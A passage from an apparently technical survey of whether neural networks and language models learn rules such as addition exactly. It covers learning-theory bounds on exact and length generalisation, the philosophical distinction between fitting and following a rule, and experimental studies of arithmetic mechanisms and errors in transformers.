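The expectation covers only randomness in the correct answer. If each case has one correct answer and an error counts as 1, then $L^*(h)$ is 0 for a function that is always right and 1 for a function that makes even one mistake. $L^*(h)$ also equals the highest risk that $h$ can have under any distribution of cases, because a distribution can put all its weight on one bad case.

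György and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want such a strict standard because nobody can predict what people will ask a general-purpose system. When a model does badly on a new benchmark, its developers add suitable training data and try again, and then somebody finds another failure of the same kind. The researchers see this as a sign that developers really want correct answers to every well-formed question. They do not apply the standard to tasks where only data define the right answer, such as speech recognition. They include navigating tax law among their examples of deduction, but it fits the standard only where the words of the law settle the case.

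The paper then shows how hard it is to learn a rule exactly from random examples. Suppose two rules give different answers on a random case with probability $p$. The chance that a sample of $n$ examples includes a case where they differ is at most $np$, so if $n$ is below $1/(2p)$, the sample probably includes none. The labels are then the same under both rules, and the learner cannot tell which rule is the target. Any learner therefore fails on at least one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4.

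For addition and the forgetful adder, this applies below about 9.3 million examples. For addition and a function that fails only when a carry starts in the units column and runs through all 20 columns, it applies below about $10^{19}$ examples. A class containing all these functions can still be easy to learn in the PAC sense, because a learner that picks the wrong one will hardly ever make a mistake.

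### Learners with no favourites

The argument so far leaves open whether a particular method can learn a particular rule, because a learner that always returned addition would never fail at addition. György and colleagues partly answer this question with a theorem about symmetric learners. A learner is symmetric if changing the training data in a certain way, such as swapping all the "yes" and "no" labels, changes the resulting function in the same way.

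Suppose a transformer reads two 32-bit numbers and has to answer 1 if the left number is at least as large as the right one, and 0 otherwise. A second rule answers 1 only if the left number is strictly larger. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability $2^{-32}$. Both rules are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the 64 bits with a threshold. This class has a VC dimension of 65, so reaching low average error takes relatively few examples.

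If the transformer starts from random weights, nothing in its design favours the symbol 0 over the symbol 1. Swapping the two symbols in every input reverses the order of any two numbers, and swapping the answers as well turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger". A training method that treats the symbols alike must therefore learn both rules equally reliably. But if the sample contains no pair of equal numbers, the two rules give the same labels, so the method cannot get both right. With fewer than $2^{31}$ random examples, about 2.1 billion, it fails on the original rule with probability at least 1/4. György and colleagues get the same kind of result for plain multilayer networks, whose training also treats all positions in the input alike.

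Far fewer examples can be enough if they are well chosen. For any linear classifier on $d$ bits, György and colleagues prove that some set of at most $2d + 2$ examples is enough for maximum-margin classification, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, to learn it. For the two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples instead of billions. However, the set has to suit the learner, and they expect a neural network trained on the same examples to do badly.

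The usual training loss is another obstacle because it rewards confidence on typical cases. György and colleagues cite an experiment in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, but ordinary training on examples of the problem destroyed that solution.

### The case for a change of goal

György and colleagues conclude that reliable deduction requires researchers to give up average performance as their main goal and pursue exact learning. They accept that present methods may eventually improve enough to remove all the mistakes that matter, and that newer models often fix the failures reported in older ones. But they argue that even a very unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic, and that a clear goal could speed up progress even if researchers keep using the same methods.

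Another objection is that nobody could check whether a system had learned a rule exactly. Testing a comparison of two $m$-bit numbers on every possible input takes $2^{2m}$ tests, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 32-bit numbers. One reply is to use formal proofs about networks and deliberate searches for failures. Another is that a goal can be worth pursuing even when success is hard to verify. These replies are reasonable, although a developer who cannot recognise success may struggle to tell which methods are working.

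György and colleagues also consider leaving the logic to conventional software. AlphaZero, for example, plays board games by using learning to guide a search that follows the rules, so poor learning can make it play badly but not illegally. This approach requires symbolic input. A learned component must first translate any question written in ordinary language, and a mistake in the translation can make the answer wrong. They cite a 2025 system that translated mathematical statements into formal language correctly 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on others.

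### Written steps and calculators

The lower bounds apply to a learner that sees random cases with their final answers. Language models also train on worked solutions, which contain far more information. Adding one column involves two digits and a possible carry, so there are only 200 different steps. A thousand worked 20-digit sums contain 20,000 steps and will almost certainly include all 200. If two versions of the step differ in one of the 200 cases, their working will differ in roughly one sum in ten, so the lower bound falls from millions of examples to about five.

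This calculation assumes that the learner applies the same step in every column. A network can learn all 200 steps and still copy the wrong digit, skip a column or fail on inputs longer than those it trained on. György and colleagues trained a transformer to solve logic puzzles by writing out each deduction before answering. Its accuracy was 1.0 on puzzles from the training distribution and 0.999 on puzzles generated in another way. Earlier networks trained without written steps had done very poorly on the second kind, so this was a large improvement, but the transformer still did not get every puzzle right.

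When a model uses a calculator, the learned part of the system does no arithmetic. The model only has to recognise that a sum is needed, copy the numbers into the calculator and report the result. An error in any of these steps still gives a wrong answer, but copying a number involves no carries, so the rare cases that make addition hard to learn exactly do not arise.

The theorems apply to a system with written steps or tools only where it must learn part of the task from random pairs of inputs and answers, and where those pairs rarely distinguish the correct rule from rival rules. They therefore do not show that such a system cannot become exact. Pretraining may also break the symmetry, since a model trained on a great deal of text no longer treats 0 and 1 alike. György and colleagues make the wider claim that statistical training causes the reasoning failures of leading models. This is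 a plausible explanation for the pattern of failures, but their theorems do not establish it.

### Identification in the limit

More training examples of the same lengths may not help a learner solve longer sums. The oldest relevant theory concerns what a learner could achieve if the training lengths kept growing.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) restates Gold's 1967 theorem on learning in the limit for strings of increasing length. Suppose a computer can list all the rules in a class, and each rule gives a yes/no answer for every string of symbols. A learner receives the correct answers for all strings up to length $N$, and then $N$ increases. Whichever rule in the class is correct, there is some length after which the learner has found it and never abandons it.

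The learner works through the list and returns the first rule that fits all the data. If the true rule is 500th on the list, at most 499 wrong rules come before it, and each gives a wrong answer for some string. Once $N$ reaches the length of the longest string needed to eliminate them, the learner returns the true rule or a duplicate of it.

Learning a rule exactly can require examples of strings it rejects as well as strings it accepts. Gold also proved that a learner that sees only accepted strings can't learn every rule in a class that contains all the finite sets of strings and at least one infinite set. A teacher can defeat any such learner by presenting strings from the infinite set and repeating those already shown until the learner guesses that they are the whole set. The teacher then adds one more string and starts repeating again, so the learner keeps changing its guess forever.

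Even with both positive and negative examples, Gold's result does not give the length at which the learner succeeds. The result covers almost any class of rules that a computer can check, including many rules that transformers fail to extend to longer inputs.

### Short programs for transformers

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which rules transformers extend to new cases. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can compute. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer, and programs have no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. A RASP-L program can compare two positions in the input or move to the next one, but it can't, for example, divide a position by two to find the middle.

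According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can perform the task at every length, a short RASP-L program can solve it, and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training distribution. The conjecture is based on a simple model of inductive bias, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the sample.

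A short program can copy a sequence of different letters by finding the last letter it wrote in the original and writing the letter that comes next. This method fails when letters repeat, because the last letter then has several possible successors. Transformers trained by Zhou and colleagues could copy sequences longer than those they were trained on when the letters were all different, but not when letters repeated.

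Addition is awkward for a transformer that writes the answer from left to right, because carries move from right to left and the transformer must match up digits in distant positions. Writing the answer backwards and labelling corresponding digits with the same letter makes the program much shorter. With these changes, most of the transformers Zhou and colleagues trained on numbers of more than 40 digits handled 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Transformers that had the labels but wrote in the usual order managed such sums only after training on the sums with evenly distributed carry lengths. A program that ignores long carries does not fit that training data.

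Zhou and colleagues describe the conjecture as a summary of what transformers do, and don't claim that a trained network's weights resemble the short program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a large transformer would easily find a short program just because one exists, since its random initial weights probably mix many computations together chaotically.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner, using a related language called C-RASP. Programs in this language count how many earlier symbols meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a program can check that brackets balance by requiring that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. If a rule has a C-RASP program, a learner that fits all the short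 strings and prefers simple transformers will eventually generalise to longer ones. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises experiments on a range of tasks in which transformers extended the rules that have C-RASP programs but not the others. Like Gold's theorem, this one does not give the training length at which generalisation begins.

### How long the training strings must be

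Chen and colleagues studied a learner that returns the simplest rule that fits its training strings, and asked what string length is enough for it to find the true rule. Their clearest result is for finite automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the true rule needs $c$ states, training on all strings up to length $2c - 2$ is enough for the learner to find it.

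An automaton can check a written sum column by column from the right. It needs three states, one each for "no carry", "carry" and "mistake found". For three states the sufficient length is four, so a learner that sees every correct and incorrect sum of up to four columns, and chooses the smallest automaton that fits, will check sums of any length correctly. It will not choose the forgetful adder, because counting eight columns takes extra states. But each column contains three digits, so the learner would have to see about a trillion strings of four columns. The guarantee also depends on choosing the smallest automaton, an inductive bias that a neural network may not have.

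For some classes, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the complexity of the rule. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists exactly when a program can decide whether any two descriptions give the same rule. Given such a bound, a program could decide this by comparing the descriptions on every string up to that length. Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages, have no computable bound because no program can decide whether two of them are equivalent.

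*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) extends this negative result to C-RASP. The proof uses polynomial equations with whole-number unknowns, such as $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$. No algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Each equation can be converted into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of various symbols in it form a solution. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If there were a computable bound on the training length, we could use it to work out how many strings to try before concluding that an equation has no solution. We could then decide every equation, which is impossible, so no such bound exists. This holds even for C-RASP programs with only two layers, and for transformers with two or more layers that do not round numbers inside attention.

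These are worst-case results about a whole class, and a particular rule may still need only short examples. In the worst case, a short program can match a simple rule on all short strings and differ from it only on much longer ones, as quus differs from addition. Yang and colleagues prove that, for transformers with rounding everywhere, strings of a length exponential in the transformer's size are sufficient to reveal any difference, and sometimes necessary. A transformer with $p$ bits of precision can accept only strings that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the letter a. With 20 bits, no string of fewer than about a million letters distinguishes this transformer from a rule that rejects everything.

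Some restricted classes have better bounds. For one-layer C-RASP programs, Chen and colleagues prove that a training length proportional to $T^2$ is enough, where $T$ measures the size of the numbers in the program. Their two-layer bound applies only to programs without certain constants, so it does not conflict with the impossibility result. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring the length of training strings after compression. A million copies of the letter a compress to a very short description, but an ordinary transformer would still have to process them all.

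In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) allow a small error $\epsilon$ instead of requiring exact answers. The output of a simple one-layer transformer depends mainly on the proportions of different symbols in the input. For every long string there is a shorter one with nearly the same proportions, so two such transformers that agree on all the short strings must nearly agree on the long ones. Above a certain minimum, the length required of the short strings grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error requires strings four times as long.

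| Class of rules | Training length that is enough |
|---|---|
| Finite automata with $c$ states (Chen and colleagues) | $2c - 2$ |
| Context-free grammars (Chen and colleagues) | No computable bound |
| One-layer C-RASP programs (Chen and colleagues) | Proportional to $T^2$ |
| C-RASP programs with two or more layers (Yang and colleagues) | No computable bound |
| Transformers that round everywhere (Yang and colleagues) | Exponential in the size of the transformer |
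| One-layer transformers, with error $\epsilon$ (Izzo and colleagues) | Proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, above a minimum |

When Izzo and colleagues require only low average error, they also have to assume some similarity between short and long strings. Otherwise, all strings up to some length might use one set of symbols and all longer strings another. Since the switch could come at any length, no training length would guarantee low average error on longer strings.

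### A few long strings or many short ones

Most of these bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to some length, which in practice is possible only for very short strings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) considers random samples and combines the number of examples with their length, for transformers that round everywhere.

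As one of these transformers reads a string, its behaviour can pass through a limited series of stages but never return to an earlier one. A rule that accepts strings containing every letter of the alphabet works in this way, since a letter that has appeared cannot disappear again. Henry and colleagues compare the learned transformer with the target and calculate a limit, $C$, on the number of stages in which their combined behaviour can change. If the alphabet has $s$ symbols, each random symbol moves an unfinished series forward with a probability of at least $1/s$. For $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error on longer strings is then at most a constant times

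$$\frac{1}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\left[\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials}\right],$$

where each trial succeeds with probability $1/s$. The constant depends on the sizes of the two transformers and the required confidence.

The table gives the results for a two-symbol alphabet and $C = 10$. The number of examples is relative to the number needed with extremely long strings, and the last column multiplies it by the string length.

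| Length $K$ | $a(K)$ | Relative number of examples | Relative number of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 0.885 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 | 40 |

With strings of nine symbols, no number of examples gives a guarantee, because the learner may never see the final stage. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond 25, longer strings hardly reduce that number and increase the total number of symbols. Henry and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers trained by ordinary methods and tested on strings five times as long as those in training. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for certain rules and distributions, so the trade-off is not just due to a loose calculation.

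The paper acknowledges that its constants are too large to give realistic numbers for actual models. The transformers it studies have no information about position beyond the order of the symbols, and they can't perform some simple tasks, such as deciding which of two letters is more common in strings of arbitrary length. The learner in the theorem either finds any transformer that fits the data or draws parameters at random until they fit, while real training adjusts the parameters in small steps.

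### Longer chains of reasoning

Length matters for written steps too, because harder problems usually take more of them. Earlier theorems showed that a transformer with suitable weights can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps it can write down. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked when a transformer can learn to do this from short examples and still do it correctly on longer ones.

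With a fixed set of symbols and the usual ways of encoding position, guaranteed length generalisation provably cannot extend beyond a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers if they can take majority votes and their size does not grow too fast with the input. Addition belongs to this class, so the result does not rule it out. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that working out whether a long logical formula is true lies outside it.

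The obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues overcome both by changing how the transformer writes its steps. Each memory location gets its own label, and each step records how a value changed as well as what it became. The transformer can then find the current value by counting changes instead of locating the most recent change. In this format, an idealised learner can learn to imitate any program and remain correct on longer problems, but the number of labels has to grow with the size of the problem.

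In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch with ordinary written steps did not extend three tasks to longer inputs: deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, evaluating logical formulas and tracking rearranged objects. Signposts and records of changes improved the results, and similar formats helped existing language models. These failures do not show that written reasoning cannot extend a rule, since a better form of written steps succeeds where the usual form fails. The theorem's guarantee still applies only beyond some training length, which the theorem does not specify.

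## Whether trained networks follow the rules they appear to follow

The theorems on length generalisation concern which answers a network gives, but two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests language models on procedures such as adding two numbers, $x$ and $y$, multiplying the sum by $y$, dividing by $y$, subtracting $y$, and multiplying by $y$ again. With $x = 5$ and $y = 8$, the steps give 13, 104, 13, 5 and 40. Most of the steps cancel out, so the result is always $x$ times $y$ unless $y$ is zero. A model could therefore multiply 5 by 8 and skip the rest. The prompt includes an instruction not to "reinterpret or optimize steps", but we can't tell from the answer 40 whether the model followed it.

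### Fitting and guiding

In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that is guided by one. In his view, behaviour fits any rule that truly describes it, but a rule guides only people who know it and can state it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that rules of grammar guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine replied that two different sets of rules can allow exactly the same sentences. Everything a speaker says then fits both sets, so showing that only one of them guides her requires further evidence.

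His own standard works badly for language models. A model can recite the rule for addition and then get its answer in some other way, so its ability to state the rule shows little about how it got the answer. Hahn and Chater's standard, that a representation of the rule has a causal effect on behaviour, is closer to what matters. Under a slightly weaker version that is easier to test, the rule for addition guides a network if some mechanism inside it produces its answers by carrying out a general procedure for adding, as the circuitry in a pocket calculator does.

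Some philosophers would say that this leaves out the most important part of following a rule. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that being committed to a rule means holding a position in a social practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and that no behavioural evidence could show that a model holds such a position. That may be right about commitment, but it doesn't affect which procedure produced a particular sum. Kripke's sceptic could also ask what makes a mechanism one for addition, which the weaker standard takes for granted.

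### What would count as evidence

The most obvious evidence that a rule guides a system is that the system handles new cases, which a lookup table could not do. But a system can get new cases right for a long time while using the wrong procedure, as the adder that fails on long carries does. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) raises the same concern about OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Reasoning models had reached superhuman scores on these puzzles, but a correct grid can come from a shortcut that relies on an accidental feature of the examples.

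A network's failure to extend a rule to new cases is ambiguous too. Someone who knows how to add will probably get a 100-digit sum wrong if she does it in her head. Linguists and psychologists call this a failure of performance that leaves her competence intact.

A more direct approach is to look for the mechanism inside the network. Researchers can read every weight of a network they have trained, which nobody can do with a brain. Once they find a candidate mechanism, they have to show that it produces the answers, because a network can contain information it never uses.

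Errors can also help show whether a system follows a rule, because a slip at one step of a procedure has predictable effects on the result. If a child adds 58 and 67 and gets 115, she has probably used the school method and forgotten to carry. An answer of 5 or 9,041 would suggest that she had done something else.

### The past-tense debate

Psychologists had an earlier version of this argument about English verbs. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to convert the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense, without giving it a rule about adding "-ed". Training started with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network first got the irregular verbs right, then began giving some of them regular endings, much as children do when they say "goed", and later got them right again. Rumelhart and McClelland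 concluded that children's speech might fit the past-tense rule without any such rule in their heads.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long criticism of the network in 1988. They argued that the childlike errors appeared because the researchers had suddenly given it a large number of regular verbs. The network also produced strange past tenses for some new verbs, such as "membled" for "mail". A rule that adds "-ed" to any regular verb, whatever it sounds like, would avoid this error. Because the network worked only from sound, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

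These were good objections to that network, which had a single layer of adjustable connections, but they did not show that larger networks would fail in the same way. Barman and colleagues observe that both sides took the target rule from linguistics and argued about whether the network had it, which is a different question from what makes a rule the target.

### Training on short sums

Barman and colleagues ran a similar test with addition. They trained six existing language models, ranging from roughly 125 million to 7 billion parameters, on 50,000 sums each. The longest numbers in training had between 6 and 30 digits, depending on the model. The researchers then tested each model on 2,000 sums with numbers of familiar lengths, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer.

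They also tried several ways to help the network. One replaces the text of each number with a numerical code, gives the network access to the digits in aligned columns, and uses a separate component to write the answer, starting with the units digit. Another keeps the text but adds numerical information to it, and trains the network to track things like carries. A third, borrowed from earlier work, labels each digit with its position in the number. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers for three of the models.

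| Model and longest training numbers | Method | Familiar lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Plain text | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| | Aligned columns | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Added numerical information | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| | Position labels | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Plain text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
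| | Added numerical information | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

A procedure for addition that works on 20 digits should also work on 23, so Barman and colleagues take the collapse in accuracy as a sign that the networks had learned regularities tied to the training lengths. This is the natural reading for the plain-text models, but the results with position labels complicate it. The labels contain nothing about carrying and only help the network line up the digits, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34%. Part of the difficulty must therefore have been in finding the right digits, and the network's score may understate how well it could add them. Barman and colleagues accept that their tests do not fully separate these two abilities.

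Whether a network extends a rule also depends on its training data. When Cai and colleagues trained transformers on addition alongside a related task with longer examples, the networks often learned to add numbers much longer than those in their addition training. This tended to happen when a network used the same attention heads (the units in a transformer that each select which positions to draw on) for both tasks. A network that reuses a component for several tasks looks more like it has a general procedure for part of the work. Cai and colleagues also taught addition to versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, saved at successive stages of its original training on ordinary text and code. None could do this kind of addition beforehand, but the versions with more of the original training extended it to longer numbers. A network's failure after one kind of training therefore doesn't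 show that it could never learn the rule.

### Giving the model the rule

Barman and colleagues also gave the model the rule in the prompt, so it did not have to infer the rule from examples. The procedure uses four registers, which hold the remaining digits of each number, the carry, and the answer so far. For 95 + 17, the registers start as (95, 17, 0, nothing). After the units column they hold (9, 1, 1, "2"), and after the tens column (0, 0, 1, "12"). The procedure then puts the last carry in front and returns 112. Each step handles one column, so longer numbers need more steps, but the steps do not get harder.

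Each model had to write out all the registers after each step and then give the sum. On 100 problems of each length, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. The rule still helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers. At 35 digits, it scored only 26% when asked for the sum directly and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way.

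Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with written steps that executed the rule correctly. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model removed the digits from the two numbers correctly but wrote a 0 into the answer at every step. Its final registers would have returned 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. This was typical. Across all lengths, the model removed digits correctly in over 99.9% of steps, but it wrote the correct carry in only 49.4%, no better than always writing the same carry, and the correct answer digit in only 14.2%.

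The model cannot have reached 96,460 by following the supplied rule, because that rule gives a different answer. Some other process produced it, probably the one the model uses when asked directly for a five-digit sum. The experiment therefore distinguishes unusually clearly between agreeing with a rule and being guided by it, although it does not show whether the other process carries out a general procedure of its own. The exact figure of 24 needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with an appendix, according to which even more lenient scoring finds no correct execution.

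The same model did much better with rules from geometry. Barman and colleagues gave ten models a criterion, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and asked 500 yes/no questions. They checked the working behind every correct answer. Guessing would get about half the questions right.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Correct answers with sound working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0 | 69.0 |
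| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4 | 17.6 |

Most of OLMo-2-32B's correct answers look like guesses, but nearly all of Qwen3-32B's came from applying the criterion, or at least came with working that applied it. The contrast with addition may arise because Qwen3-32B can answer a five-digit sum without any working, so it need not rely on the steps it writes. It does need working to test whether a point lies on a sphere.

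A further experiment tested finding a rule separately from applying it. The models read a word problem, such as one about a woman who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and wrote a general formula, here $(a - b - c)d$. They then applied the formula to a new problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. It did about as badly on the large quantities when it didn't have to write a formula first, so the trouble was mainly with long arithmetic.

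These results apply to models of up to 70 billion parameters under particular conditions. Barman and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which a model writes extended reasoning before it responds, and limited each answer in the addition experiment to 7,168 tokens.

### How a small network adds days of the week

Small networks provide the clearest evidence of a general mechanism. Much of it concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the days of the week. If Monday is day 0, then Friday is day 4, and five days after Friday is day 9. A week has seven days, so we subtract 7 to get day 2, which is Wednesday. In general, $a + b$ modulo $P$ is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $P$.

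We can treat each number as a turn around a circle. If one day is a seventh of a turn, four days and then five days make nine sevenths, which ends up in the same place as two sevenths. The wrapping around happens automatically. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes how a network with a single hidden layer can use this idea when $P$ is an odd prime number. Each hidden unit has a frequency $w$, which is how many times it goes around the circle as the input runs from 0 to $P$, and two random starting angles, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. For the inputs $a$ and $b$, it computes

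$$u = \max\left\{0,\; \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi w a}{P} + \phi_1\right) + \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi w b}{P} + \phi_2\right)\right\}.$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$. The unit's contribution to that score is $u$ multiplied by

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi w c}{P} + \phi_1 + \phi_2\right).$$

The network averages the contributions of all its units and outputs the answer with the highest score.

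To see why this works, call the two angles in the formula for $u$ $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and let $\delta = 2\pi w(c - a - b)/P$. The output weight is then

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta + \delta) = \cos(\alpha + \beta)\cos\delta - \sin(\alpha + \beta)\sin\delta.$$

Because the starting angles are random, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equally likely to take any values. Reversing the signs of both leaves $u$ unchanged but reverses $\sin(\alpha + \beta)$, so the last term averages out to zero. Averaging $u\cos(\alpha + \beta)$ over all angles gives $4/(3\pi^2)$, or about 0.135. The expected contribution of a unit is therefore

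$$0.135 \times \cos\left(\frac{2\pi w(c - a - b)}{P}\right).$$

This is largest when $c - a - b$ is a multiple of $P$, which is true only for the correct answer. With enough units, the random variation averages out and the network almost certainly picks the correct answer.

The next table shows the expected scores for the days of the week, as a proportion of the maximum.

| Distance from the correct day | Frequency 1 only | Frequencies 1 and 3 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
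|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.56 | −0.17 |

With one frequency, Tuesday and Thursday score nearly two thirds as high as Wednesday, so a little random variation could make one of them score highest. Frequency 3 gives those two days very low scores, so Wednesday leads by a wide margin when the two frequencies are combined.

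Researchers have found the same structure in trained networks, so it is more than a theoretical possibility. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that when a two-layer network was trained to add four numbers modulo 47, its weights formed cosine waves, with one main frequency per neuron. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks with different designs, including transformers, all learn versions of one algorithm, even where earlier researchers thought they had found several.

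They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem implies, for example, that the remainders on division by 5 and 7 identify any number from 0 to 34. If the remainders are 3 and 2, the number must be 23. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to numbers that are roughly evenly spaced, and several groups together leave just one. McCracken and colleagues find that the number of features a deeper network needs grows only with the logarithm of $P$.

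By the weaker standard, the rule for modular addition guides these networks, because their mechanism is general, produces the answers, and works for pairs outside the training sample. The mechanism is nothing like the method most people would use, so a network can be guided by a rule without applying it as a person would. But modular addition is an easy case because it is finite. With $P = 47$ there are only 2,209 pairs, and the network cannot receive a number above 46. It never has to extend the rule to longer inputs, which is where the networks trained on ordinary addition failed.

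### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined the inner workings of language models, mainly from Meta's Llama family, as they answered arithmetic questions without written steps. It found many separate neurons that each apply a rough test and make some answers more likely, a combination the paper calls a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, responds when the result is between 4 and 6 and favours outputs such as "5" and "005". No single neuron gets the answer right reliably, but their combined effect often does.

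For 34 + 58, one heuristic might favour answers between 85 and 95, and another answers that end in 2. Only 92 satisfies both. The algorithm for modular addition similarly combines several partial clues. The two methods differ mainly in how well their clues cover the possible cases. The cosine waves combine to give the correct answer the highest score for every pair, while a collection of heuristics may fail on pairs where too few of them apply or where several favour a wrong answer. A network could presumably fall anywhere between these extremes, so classifying it as either an algorithm or a bag of heuristics may be too crude.

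Barman and colleagues show that internal evidence can mislead about whether a network has learned to add. They tested whether a simple linear formula could recover the last digit of a sum from the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B just before it answers. The formula succeeded 12.7% of the time after plain-text training, when guessing would achieve 10%, and 84.8% of the time after training with added numerical information. Yet the network trained on plain text still got 94.4% of familiar sums right, perhaps because it writes the leading digit first and works out the last digit later. The network trained with numerical information got only 0.1% right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

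### Stronger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told it to write only the answer. Without a tool for running code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

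Most of the errors followed one of two patterns. Some came from misaligned digits. For example, the sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but adding them with the first number shifted one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as a misalignment if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum of this kind, which would happen by chance only about once in 50,000 answers. Others were what they call close carries, where the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, the two types made up 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

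The misalignments look like errors by a system that really is adding. The wrong answer begins as the correct answer to a slightly different sum, so the model seems to have added correctly but used the wrong digits. GPT-5 did better when the numbers had a multiple of three digits. It processes numbers in groups of three digits, and a shorter group at the end probably makes them harder to line up.

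The forgotten carries are concentrated in columns that add up to exactly 10, which suggests that the models estimate whether a column is big enough to carry. If the models used the school method and sometimes forgot to carry, most of the forgotten carries would come from columns above 10, because with random digits only about a fifth of the columns that create a carry add up to exactly 10. Estimating would make sense for a system that writes the answer from left to right and has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached.

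Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors were roughly independent of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets $n$ of them right with probability $(1 - p)^n$. A typical 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so a model with an error rate of 2% per close carry would get them all right about 74% of the time. Such a model could look reliable on short numbers and poor on long ones while using the same method for both.

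Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop this idea for models that write out their reasoning. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using about 200,000 prompts. In their account, attention is always slightly inaccurate, the inaccuracies accumulate over a long task, and the model makes a mistake when the total passes a threshold. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions and a task of length $c$, it simplifies to

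$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

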